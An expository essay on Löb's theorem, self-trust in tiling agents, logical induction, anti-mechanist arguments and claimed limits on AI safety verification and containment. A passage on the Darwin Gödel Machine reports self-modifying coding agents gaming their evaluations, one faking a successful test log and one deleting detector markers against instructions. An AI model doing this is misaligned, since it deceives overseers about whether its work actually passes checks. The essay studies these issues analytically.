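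Andrew Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that such general arguments run into a version of the same theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length that grows fast enough compared with log k, which is roughly the number of symbols needed to write k. Suppose T proves that, for all large enough k,

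□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then T proves p(k) for all large enough k. The proof follows Löb's argument while counting symbols. The intermediate proofs involve only k and a few fixed formulas, so for large k they fit within the limit f(k).

Critch used the theorem to make programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Consider a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate. Let p(k) be the statement that this program cooperates with a copy of itself. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) is true by design. By Critch's theorem, the two copies therefore cooperate for all large enough k.

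By the theorem, a parent can give a general proof that bounded searches are trustworthy only where T already proves the conclusion for large k. The parent can still prove that a successor with one particular search limit is trustworthy, but the lower bound on proofs of Con_T(m) means that this proof must get longer as the limit increases.

### Requiring the same proof check

The parent could instead require every successor to run the same proof check. Every later action would then be backed by a T-proof, and anyone who believes T is sound would expect those actions to be good.

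This works for some systems. The operating system that protects a file could accept a new version only if it comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and if a comparison of the code shows that the checker and the replacement mechanism are unchanged. Fallenstein and Kumar explain that the people who verify the original system then have to justify the reflection principle only once, which they can do with a stronger theory. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, similarly asks whether a fixed "meta level" would be enough while the rest of the system becomes very powerful.

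The restriction prevents any later version from correcting a bug in the checker. Under such a rule, Lean's developers could not have repaired their kernel in July 2026. A successor also could not move to a stronger theory, or replace the checker with a faster one, even if the new checker had been proved correct.

A code comparison also covers only replacements made through the official mechanism. An agent might instead direct a robot to build a second machine of a quite different design, or hand a task to a program that someone else wrote. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model these are ordinary actions, and the agent has to judge them by the same rule as any other. Hard-wired permission to build copies of itself would not cover them.

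The permission is also risky if the goal is for something to happen eventually. An agent whose goal is for someone to press a button could build a copy with the same check, and that copy could do the same, and so on forever. Every agent would obey the rule, but the button would never be pressed. An endless series of idle copies does no harm if the goal is something like never overwriting a file. A deadline can turn the first kind of goal into the second. The check can enforce the condition "noon never passes with the button unpressed", because the last agent before noon cannot satisfy it by leaving the button to another copy.

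## Self-trust based on probability or testing

The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model act only on proofs, so Löb's theorem makes it hard for them to approve their successors. People seldom have a proof that their own reasoning is reliable, and instead think it likely or point to its track record. Researchers have tried to base self-trust on each of these weaker kinds of evidence.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

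By Tarski's theorem, the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. But Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can describe the probabilities assigned to its own sentences almost exactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

Let P assign a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ. P is *coherent* for a theory T if its values could come from choosing a complete, consistent extension of T at random, with P(φ) as the chance that the chosen extension contains φ. Every theorem of T then has probability 1. We then add a symbol, prob, to the language to stand for P. Since P also covers sentences that contain this symbol, it gives probabilities to statements about its own values.

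Ideally, P would know its values exactly. For all fractions a and b, we would have

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < prob(φ) < b) = 1.

The diagonal lemma shows that a probability assignment P cannot give probability 1 to exactly the true strict bounds on its own probabilities. The lemma provides a sentence G equivalent to "prob(G) < 1", where prob is the symbol for P. If P(G) is below 1, then P gives probability 1 to "prob(G) < 1", and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then P also gives probability 1 to "prob(G) < 1", so P(G) must be below 1, which is again a contradiction. Christiano and colleagues therefore required only that P give probability 1 to every true strict bound, and allowed it to give probability 1 to some false ones.

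**Reflection condition.** If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < prob(φ) < b) = 1.

P(G) can now equal 1. In that case, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that prob(G) is less than 1, and also to the statements that it is more than 0.9, more than 0.99 and so on. The first statement is false, but the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

The same small error deals with the liar sentence. Let L be equivalent to "prob(L) < 0.8". If P(L) were above 0.8, P would be certain of that and hence certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0. If P(L) were below 0.8, P would be certain that L is true, so P(L) would be 1. So P(L) must be exactly 0.8. If P were certain of this exact value, it would also be certain that L is false, but the reflection condition only makes P certain that prob(L) is within any given margin of 0.8. P gives an 80% chance to prob(L) being slightly below 0.8. *Walkthrough of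 "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* goes through this example and sketches the proof that a suitable P exists.

For any coherent P, list all the true statements of the form a < P(φ) < b, with the symbol prob in place of P. Let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on the list. We need a P that belongs to f(P).

1. **f(P) is never empty.** T does not mention prob, so we can take any model of T and let prob stand for P in it. Everything on the list is then true, and the assignment that gives probability 1 to whatever is true in this model belongs to f(P).
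2. **f(P) is convex.** The average of two assignments that are certain of the list is also certain of it.
3. **f has a closed graph.** Suppose that P₁, P₂, … approach P, that Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and that each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n. Those Qₙ are certain of the matching statement, so Q is too, and Q belongs to f(P).

The set of all coherent assignments is convex and compact. Under these conditions, the infinite-dimensional extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to f(P).

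The small error matters in the third step, which would fail for a statement such as "prob(φ) = 0.8" because that can be true of P and false of every Pₙ. The continuous range of values also matters, because the map from x to 1 − x swaps 0 and 1 but leaves 1/2 unchanged.

### What probabilistic reflection does not give

The proof shows that P exists but not how to compute it, as the blog post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. P satisfies its reflection condition, but it cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that the condition holds, because a contradiction would follow.

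Certainty about certainty causes problems even in very weak systems. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1".

- Suppose λ has probability 1. By the principle, it is certain that λ has probability 1, and hence certain that λ is false. Both λ and its negation would then have probability 1, which is impossible.
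- So λ does not have probability 1, which is what λ states. We have now proved λ, and the system gives probability 1 to whatever it proves. This is a contradiction.

The principle corresponds to D3, one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem. Christiano and colleagues' P avoids the contradiction by violating the principle, since it assigns probability 1 both to G and to the statement that P(G) is slightly less than 1.

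G reveals another drawback. For every n, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that prob(G) is greater than 1 − 1/n and less than 1. If probabilities add up over infinitely many cases, P also assigns probability 1 to all these statements holding together, which would make the gap between prob(G) and 1 smaller than every ordinary fraction. Theories about the ordinary numbers allow no such gap. The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that P must give probability 0 to any set of theories about the ordinary numbers. Requiring probabilities to add up only over finitely many cases avoids this.

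According to *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), if one instead insists on the ordinary numbers, every arithmetical truth has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0. No arithmetical formula can define such a probability function, because that formula would also define arithmetical truth.

### A market in sentences

A coherent probability assignment is a poor model of a real reasoner, because it gives probability 1 to every theorem, however hard it is to prove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm whose probabilities become coherent only in the limit. These probabilities are computable, unlike Christiano and colleagues' P.

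The algorithm runs a market. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability of φ. Meanwhile, a slow prover outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. It *exploits* the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, considering only the truth assignments that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

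Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can prove this only for one input at a time. Let φₙ be the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2". If the price of φₙ on day n kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for a proof of φₙ and make at least 10 cents. Since no trader can exploit the market, the price of φₙ on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even though the proof of φₙ may appear millions of days later.

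To set prices that no trader can exploit, the algorithm first combines the traders into one, with a budget for each and less weight for those further down the list. Consider a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so no more than $1 over all days.

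Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous functions, so traders must respond gradually to small changes in price. Otherwise a liar sentence could leave the market with no balancing price. Let L be equivalent to "the price of L on day n is below 80 cents". A trader that bought L below 80 cents and sold it at 80 or above would trade at every price. When traders respond gradually, a balancing price exists, and for large n it is very close to 80 cents.

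### Confidence in consistency

Assume that PA is sound and that the prover publishes its theorems. Take any computable function f, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of the sentence

"no PA-proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer"

approaches $1. PA proves each of these sentences too, but the proofs may appear only much later. The result also holds for the consistency of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, even with a prover that knows only PA.

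This alone would not be impressive, since a program that presumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would do equally well. But a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. Given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

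The price of Con(PA) itself approaches a number strictly between $0 and $1. If it fell towards $0, a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than its dollar but would own more and more shares. PA never refutes Con(PA), so every share might still pay out, and the trader would exploit the market. The same argument with ¬Con(PA) shows that the price cannot approach $1 either.

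The limit need not be high, and it varies between logical inductors. The theorems supplied to an inductor never rule out models of PA in which a nonstandard number encodes a proof of a contradiction, so the inductor still assigns that possibility some probability in the limit.

### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor also satisfies a probabilistic version of the reflection principle. Let f(n) be a computable later day. For large n, Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem states roughly that

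the price of φ on day n, given that its price on day f(n) will be above p, is at least p.

A logical inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being 95%, is at least 95%, even if φ otherwise looks unlikely. The reflection principle is the analogous statement about proof, that φ holds if T proves it. T cannot prove most of the useful instances of that principle, but a logical inductor satisfies the probabilistic version for every efficiently computable sequence of sentences.

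The word "roughly" refers to a soft threshold. The exact theorem gives only partial weight to a later price barely above p, and full weight to one a little higher. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would be false. Let L be the sentence "the price of L on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Given that the later price is 50 cents or more, L is false despite that price. With the soft threshold, the market can trust its later prices in general and still differ from them on sentences like L.

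All these results describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if every price on day 23 were set to zero, because the definition does not constrain any finite set of days. There is also no computable limit on how long prices take to settle. If there were, a program could decide whether φ is a theorem by waiting that long and checking whether φ's price was close to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It also does not choose which questions to work on, which any agent with limited time has to do.

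### Updateless agents

An agent's probabilities alone do not determine whether it would keep its own design. Demski and colleagues study this question for *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $45 on average. An ordinary agent that has already seen heads refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays, so its design does not tile. An updateless agent pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

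Demski and colleagues' first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with a response for every possible observation. The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it rewrote its code to behave that way. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is easy, but the theorem involves little trust, because the agent has already settled every later action in a single calculation.

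The second theorem is about an agent that chooses each action separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice and won't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other press to be red, it will press red too, even though it could gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. The theorem rules out such cases with a coordination assumption: if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when considered separately.

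Demski and colleagues object that their own theorem relies too heavily on this assumption. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions, and nothing about how it makes those decisions gives it a reason to trust itself.

A third theorem partly supplies one. The agent knows the rule it will use to choose later, but not what it will choose, and reasons from that rule. The theorem still needs a coordination assumption, though a weaker one, and each self-modification may change only one response. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

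They hope to replace this with realistic uncertainty by building on logical induction. One difficulty is that an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything.

Even the best version of these theorems would show only that an agent has no incentive to change. An agent with a harmful goal could satisfy all the assumptions, and would then have no incentive to change either.

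### From proofs to benchmarks

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise. While one part of the machine acts, another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now gives a higher expected reward than continuing the search. Because further searching might find a better rewrite, such a proof also shows that waiting for one is not worthwhile.

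The machine's proofs can be trusted only if its axioms about the hardware and surroundings, its proof checker, and its reward formula are correct. The machine also skips any helpful rewrite that it has not proved will help. This requirement would exclude nearly every change to a program built around a large language model, since nobody knows how to prove that a new prompt or editing tool will make such a program better at its work.

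In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit files. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. Use the record of the parent's failures to propose an improvement, and have the parent edit its own code accordingly.
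3. Test the child on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps weaker agents, because a change that does not help at first may lead to a useful one later. The language model and the rules for choosing parents stay the same.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Newer models score much higher, but these gains came entirely from changes to the code around an unchanged model. For example, the agents added better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that compares several attempted solutions.

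Some agents gamed the measures. One wrote a fake log of a successful test run and later took it as evidence that its code worked. The researchers then tried to select for agents that did this less, using a detector that looked for special markers in the output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions.

The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues, chooses parents by the results of their whole line of descent, because an agent's own score had proved a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and colleagues let agents edit the procedure that proposes changes, and applied the method to tasks other than programming, such as reviewing papers. Both systems still rely on tests to decide which changes to build on.

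### What each kind of evidence guarantees

| Evidence | What it establishes | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| a proof in T | the stated property, in every case | T, the checker and the statement |
| a logical inductor's price | that no efficient trader can gain without limit from the market's errors | that the market has run for long enough |
| a test score | the success rate on similar tasks, within a margin of error | that the tasks resemble real use and the score measures the right thing |

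Testing avoids Löb's theorem, because nobody has to reason about what the successor will prove. But it gives only weak guarantees against rare failures. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without an error, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases of the same kind. For the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases, we would need about three million tests without an error. These figures assume that the system behaves the same way outside the tests, and that nobody chose it from many candidates because it passed them.

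Errors also accumulate when a system rewrites itself repeatedly. Suppose that each new version has a 99% chance of preserving some safety property, independently of the others, and that tests do not detect the failures. The chance that the property survives 100 rewrites in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

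## What the theorems have been said to show about minds and AI

Proofs, market prices and test scores all depend on something that the system itself cannot verify and people have to trust. Some philosophers have concluded from the theorems that human minds have an outside view that no machine could have, and some computer scientists have concluded that nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe. The theorems are correct, so any mistake must lie in the steps from them to these conclusions.

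### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J.R. Lucas gave the best-known argument about minds. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, matches each machine with a formal theory T, whose theorems are the arithmetical sentences that the machine can produce as true. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that some machine can do everything my mind can do.
2. Its theory T contains ordinary arithmetic, and T is consistent, because a mind does not assert just anything.
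3. By Gödel's first theorem, T does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. I can see that G is true.
5. So my mind can do something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The argument applies equally to every machine, so Lucas concludes that no machine is equivalent to a mind. Adding G to the machine's axioms only gives a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Turing had remarked in 1950 that catching out one machine in this way is not a triumph over all machines at once. Lucas reasonably answered that a mechanist, who holds that the mind is a machine, has to produce one particular machine that matches the mind, so it is enough to refute each candidate as it is proposed. Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies to machines directly, but Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explains that Gödel's theorem offered more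 because it raises questions about truth.

Gödel's theorem establishes only that G is true *if T is consistent*. To see that G is true without that condition, a person would have to know that T is consistent, and T is supposed to match everything a person could ever prove. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. The machine can also prove the conditional statement, since T proves Con(T) → G, so the mind has no advantage there.

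Being outside a theory is not enough to tell whether it is consistent. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, gives the example of NF, a set theory that the philosopher W.V. Quine proposed in 1937, whose consistency was still in doubt. Randall Holmes eventually found a very long proof that NF is consistent, and Sky Wilshaw finished checking it in Lean in 2024.

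Lucas knew that his argument depends on human minds being consistent. He replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But people can be willing to correct contradictions without knowing whether any remain. Frege, for example, would have corrected his axioms if he had known about Russell's paradox in time.

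Lucas later presented the argument as a game in which the mechanist offers a machine and vouches for its consistency. Krajewski objects that no program can list all and only the consistent machines, so a mechanist who always vouched correctly would already have a non-mechanical ability. There is also a simpler objection: if a person accepts the machine's Gödel sentence G because the mechanist vouches for its consistency, a second machine that accepts the same assurance can prove G too.

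Krajewski also proves a general theorem about such games. Suppose a computable procedure F beats every consistent machine, meaning that, given the machine's number, F returns an arithmetical sentence the machine does not produce. For inconsistent machines, F may return anything or nothing. Then the set of all F's answers is inconsistent.

*Proof.* A program can list F's answers, so some machine, number k, produces exactly those sentences. If they were consistent, F(k) would be a sentence that machine k does not produce. But F(k) is one of F's answers, so machine k does produce it.

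Anyone who follows a fixed procedure like Lucas's and asserts every answer ends up with contradictory beliefs. A person could avoid this by answering in a way that no program can imitate, but that assumes what Lucas set out to prove. The other way to avoid it is to begin each answer with "if this machine is consistent", which a machine can also do.

### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He took seriously the possibility that we are a machine without knowing which one, but thought it implausible, partly because the program of any such machine should be simple enough for us to understand in principle. Putnam replied that we might have a program's complete text and still have no idea what it does.

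Penrose had also doubted that natural selection could produce a suitable program, because the slightest mutation would tend to make it useless. Krajewski answers that the logical possibility of such a program is enough to block the argument. Large language models have since made that possibility less remote. Training builds them through a huge number of small changes, and engineers who have all of a model's parameters still cannot tell from them which theorems it will output.

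Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the second book contains another argument, which most commentators had ignored:

1. Suppose that I am the machine F.
2. I know that my mathematical reasoning is sound. On this supposition, F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F with the extra premise "I am F".
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. I have just derived that sentence from the premise "I am F", so F′ can derive it too.
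5. A sound F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F.

This version of the argument is harder to answer because it does not require anyone to inspect a machine. Chalmers argues that its fault is the claim to know one's own soundness. By Löb's argument, any reasoner, machine or not, falls into contradiction if it is certain of its own soundness, knows what it believes and can follow simple logic. Since the contradiction arises without the supposition "I am F", it gives no reason to reject that supposition.

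### Minds that are not machines

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) takes this point further in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, starting with the Knower paradox. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "I do not know G". Whatever I know is true, so if I know G, then G is true and I do not know it. Therefore I do not know G. G is equivalent to that, so G is true. I seem to have proved G from things I know, but the proof also shows that I do not know it.

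The Knower paradox does not assume that a program could list my knowledge, so it also arises for a mind that no machine can imitate. Lucas relied on the same step as the paradox, from "I have followed a proof of G" to "I know G". Schwarz concludes that our concept of mathematical knowledge is subtly inconsistent and cannot support a serious philosophical argument. That may be too strong, but anyone who uses this step to refute mechanism needs to explain why it fails for the Knower sentence.

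Schwarz also gives a version about belief, which does not assume that beliefs are true. It concerns a mind that accepts PA and, whenever it believes something, believes that it does. The mind must also accept this fact about itself. The derivability conditions then hold for "follows from what I believe", and Löb's theorem applies. If the mind's beliefs are consistent, the formal sentence stating that no contradiction follows from them does not itself follow from them.

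Schwarz first inferred that such a mind cannot consistently believe its own mathematical beliefs to be consistent. A reader objected that someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 could also believe, in the ordinary way, that their mathematical beliefs are consistent, without believing any long arithmetical sentence that expresses this. Schwarz accepted this. The result about the arithmetical sentence still stands, and it is enough to show that a mind does not escape the limit merely by not being a machine.

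### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, which Cheng (2020), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, quotes, Gödel argued that at least one of these must be true:

- The human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine.
- There are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that the human mind can never solve.

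Let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that an idealised mind could prove, and assume that they are all true. If no machine lists K, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine lists K, K omits some true sentence, since no machine can list exactly the truths of arithmetic. The mind cannot prove that sentence, and cannot refute it either, because everything in K is true.

This argument is valid, but it is about a mind with unlimited time and memory that never makes a mistake. An actual person proves only finitely many sentences in a lifetime, and a machine can print any finite list.

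Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no arithmetical problem is beyond it, but admitted to having no convincing proof of either. Later logicians worked out exactly what remains possible. They added to PA an operator for "the idealised mind can know that" and a predicate for truth. The axioms state, among other things, that whatever the mind can know is true and that the mind can draw logical conclusions. Because "can know that" is an operator instead of a predicate of code numbers, nobody can use the diagonal lemma to build the Knower sentence. Gödel's disjunction is provable in this system, and Cheng reports these results about three forms of mechanism:

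| Claim | Is it consistent with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the mind can know. | yes (William Reinhardt, 1985) |
| The mind can know that some machine does this. | yes (Timothy Carlson, 2000) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind can know does this. | no (Reinhardt, 1985) |

We could therefore be machines, and could even know that we are, but could not know which machine we are. Gödel had suggested something similar to the philosopher Hao Wang in 1972, that people might discover by experiment a theorem-proving machine that matches mathematical intuition but could not prove that it does. This argument does not depend on Artemov's more contested view that machines can establish their own consistency.

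### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A recent theorem looks like a return to Lucas's conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system A that receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. They define three properties:

- A is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A is *trusted* by a group of people if they all assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
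- A is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, A has some chance of solving it too.

**Theorem.** No system is accurate, trusted and human-level.

The problem that defeats A is to determine whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. In the simplest case A always finishes and involves no chance. Consider this program:

```
goedel():
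    if A(the text of goedel) = "well-behaved":
        loop for ever
    else:
        return 0
```

This is `dodge`, the program that defeated a sound verifier, except that it loops forever instead of crashing. An accurate A does not classify the program as well-behaved, so the program returns 0 and is well-behaved. People who trust A can follow this short proof and solve the problem, but A can never solve it.

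Panigrahy and Sharan also cover systems that use random choices or sometimes run for ever. Their program takes two inputs, a program P and a record of a run. If the record shows A running on P and concluding that P is well-behaved, the program runs P on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of the output. In every other case it returns 0. If A is accurate, this program always halts. If A could ever call it well-behaved, then giving it its own text and the record of that run would produce an output that differs from itself. (The paper states that A can never give this answer, accurate or not. That is too strong, because an inaccurate A could give it, and the program would then call itself for ever, like `flip`. The theorem only needs the accurate case.)

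A similar result holds for problems with a time limit. For any number of steps N, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within N steps, given that A is accurate. But A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly N steps itself. Another result replaces accuracy with calibration, so A's stated probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones. People can then prove that a particular program halts with a probability of at least 99%, but A always abstains on it.

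The mathematics is sound apart from that detail, but the gap it shows may not be between humans and AI. A second machine, B, with the axiom "A is accurate" can carry out the same short proof and answer "well-behaved". Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an improved system A′ could solve A's problem, and point out that A′ would then have a problem of its own that it cannot solve. That is true, but B could be a copy of A with one extra assumption, so it does not need to be generally better than A.

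The roles can also be reversed. Suppose a program shows its own text to a person, Alice, then loops forever if she types "well-behaved" and stops otherwise. If Alice is never wrong, she cannot type that. But Bob, who trusts her, can work out that the program stops, and so can a machine that assumes she is never wrong. By the paper's definition, Alice is not a human-level reasoner. The gap is between a system and an observer who trusts it, and either could be a person or a machine.

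The definition of "human-level" hides this because it compares people who have the premise "A is accurate" with a system that lacks it. Suppose that A searches without limit for ZFC proofs and calls a program well-behaved only when it finds one. If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove that looping programs halt, and A would be wrong about them. ZFC therefore cannot prove that A is accurate, since that would prove its own consistency. The people who "provably" solve A's problem rely on an assumption that ZFC cannot prove, and their solution is only as reliable as that assumption.

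Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that a system people rightly trust can never establish everything that follows from their trust in it, but they do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

### From every verifier to this system

Other arguments aim to show that nobody can make AI safe. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider a control program that would stop a superintelligent machine before it harmed anyone. Their argument amounts to this:

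1. To contain the machine, the control program must determine whether what the machine is about to run would cause harm.
2. The machine could run any program at all, so the control program must be able to determine this for every program.
3. No program can do that.
4. So nobody can guarantee containment.

The third step is correct, by essentially the same proof as Rice's theorem. The argument's mistake is to require a perfect test. Like any sound verifier, a control program can block everything it has not shown to be harmless, including some harmless programs. It could also stop every program after 1,000 steps, or allow the machine only a few actions. A control program may block too much to be useful, and a clever machine might find a way round it. Both are serious worries about real containment, but neither follows from the halting problem.

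Many arguments of this kind make the same mistake about "every" and "some". Computability theory establishes the first of these statements, and the arguments need the last:

- For every verifier, there is a safe system that it fails to approve.
- There is a safe system that every verifier fails to approve.
- This particular system is one that every verifier fails to approve.

Neither step follows. Lucas mentioned a similar pair of statements: every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others. In the same way, the proof builds a system like `dodge` to defeat one chosen verifier, and a different verifier may approve it easily. No verifier works for all operating system kernels, but people have verified one of them, seL4.

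A given theory may be unable to prove that a particular system is safe. Suppose a robot runs the 215-state machine that searches ZF for a contradiction, and does something dangerous if the machine halts. If ZF is consistent, the robot is safe, but ZFC cannot prove that it is. To show that a real AI system has this problem, someone would have to identify a feature of its design that makes its safety depend on a question the theory cannot settle.

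*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) argues that no agent can determine, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how long its own predictions will stay accurate. It adds that because there are infinitely many possible agents, a statement about how long an agent's predictions will stay accurate must be true but unprovable for at least one of them. This does not follow, because an infinite set need not contain a member with a given property, just as none of the infinitely many even numbers is odd. Even if one such agent exists, the argument does not identify it.

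### Complexity and compliance

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit on checking individual actions instead of whole systems. A string x records an input, an AI system's output and the policy that the output should obey. Hasan proves that, for any sound formal theory T and all large enough n, T does not prove any statement of the form

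"x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n".

The paper concludes that T cannot certify every compliant action once the complexity exceeds some bound. This does not follow, because a verifier only has to prove the first half of the statement, that the action complies. T fails to prove the whole statement, whatever the policy is, because by Chaitin's theorem it cannot prove the second half, "K(x) > n".

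Under the policy "brake if and only if the first digit of the sensor data is 1", checking compliance requires only the first digit and the state of the brake, even if the data is a million random digits and K(x) is therefore very large. Even Q can prove compliance in every compliant case. There are plenty of compliant cases, as Hasan's theorem about their complexity requires.

Hasan recommends that each action come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible, since proof-carrying code works this way, but it does not fit the paper's conclusion, because if T had no proof that an action complies, nobody could attach one.

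### Building only what can be proved

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Gabriel de Melo and colleagues (2025) accept that, by Rice's theorem, no program can test whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some chosen standard. They argue that we can avoid this problem by running only systems built from operations with proven properties. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt.

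Requiring a proof for each system avoids the problem of testing every system, but excludes those without a proof. It works best for properties that still hold when parts are combined. If two procedures never write outside their own memory, then running one after the other doesn't either. But two harmless answers may together tell someone how to do something dangerous. A guarantee of halting also gives limited protection, since a program can do a great deal of damage before it halts.

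Two proposals would apply the same policy to powerful AI. *Provably Safe Systems*, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), proposes running such systems only on hardware and software that carry proofs that they meet their specifications. AI would do most of the work of finding the proofs, and might also extract from a neural network an ordinary program that is easier to verify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), describes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof may bound a probability instead of establishing certainty.

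Incompleteness is a minor difficulty for these proposals. Some safe designs will have no proof in the chosen theory, in which case the builders must change the design or accept a stronger theory. Incompleteness matters more if the system may replace its own verifier, because the Löbian obstacle then applies and people have to use a stronger theory to justify the replacement. The size of neural networks is a more pressing problem because verifying them takes so much computation, though better methods or different designs could reduce the amount needed.

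The hardest objections are about the specification and the model of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach because we can only prove things about rough approximations of it. To prove that a new drug will harm nobody, for example, one would need an accurate model of every patient's body and a formal definition of "harm". These objections would remain even if arithmetic had a complete theory and halting were decidable.

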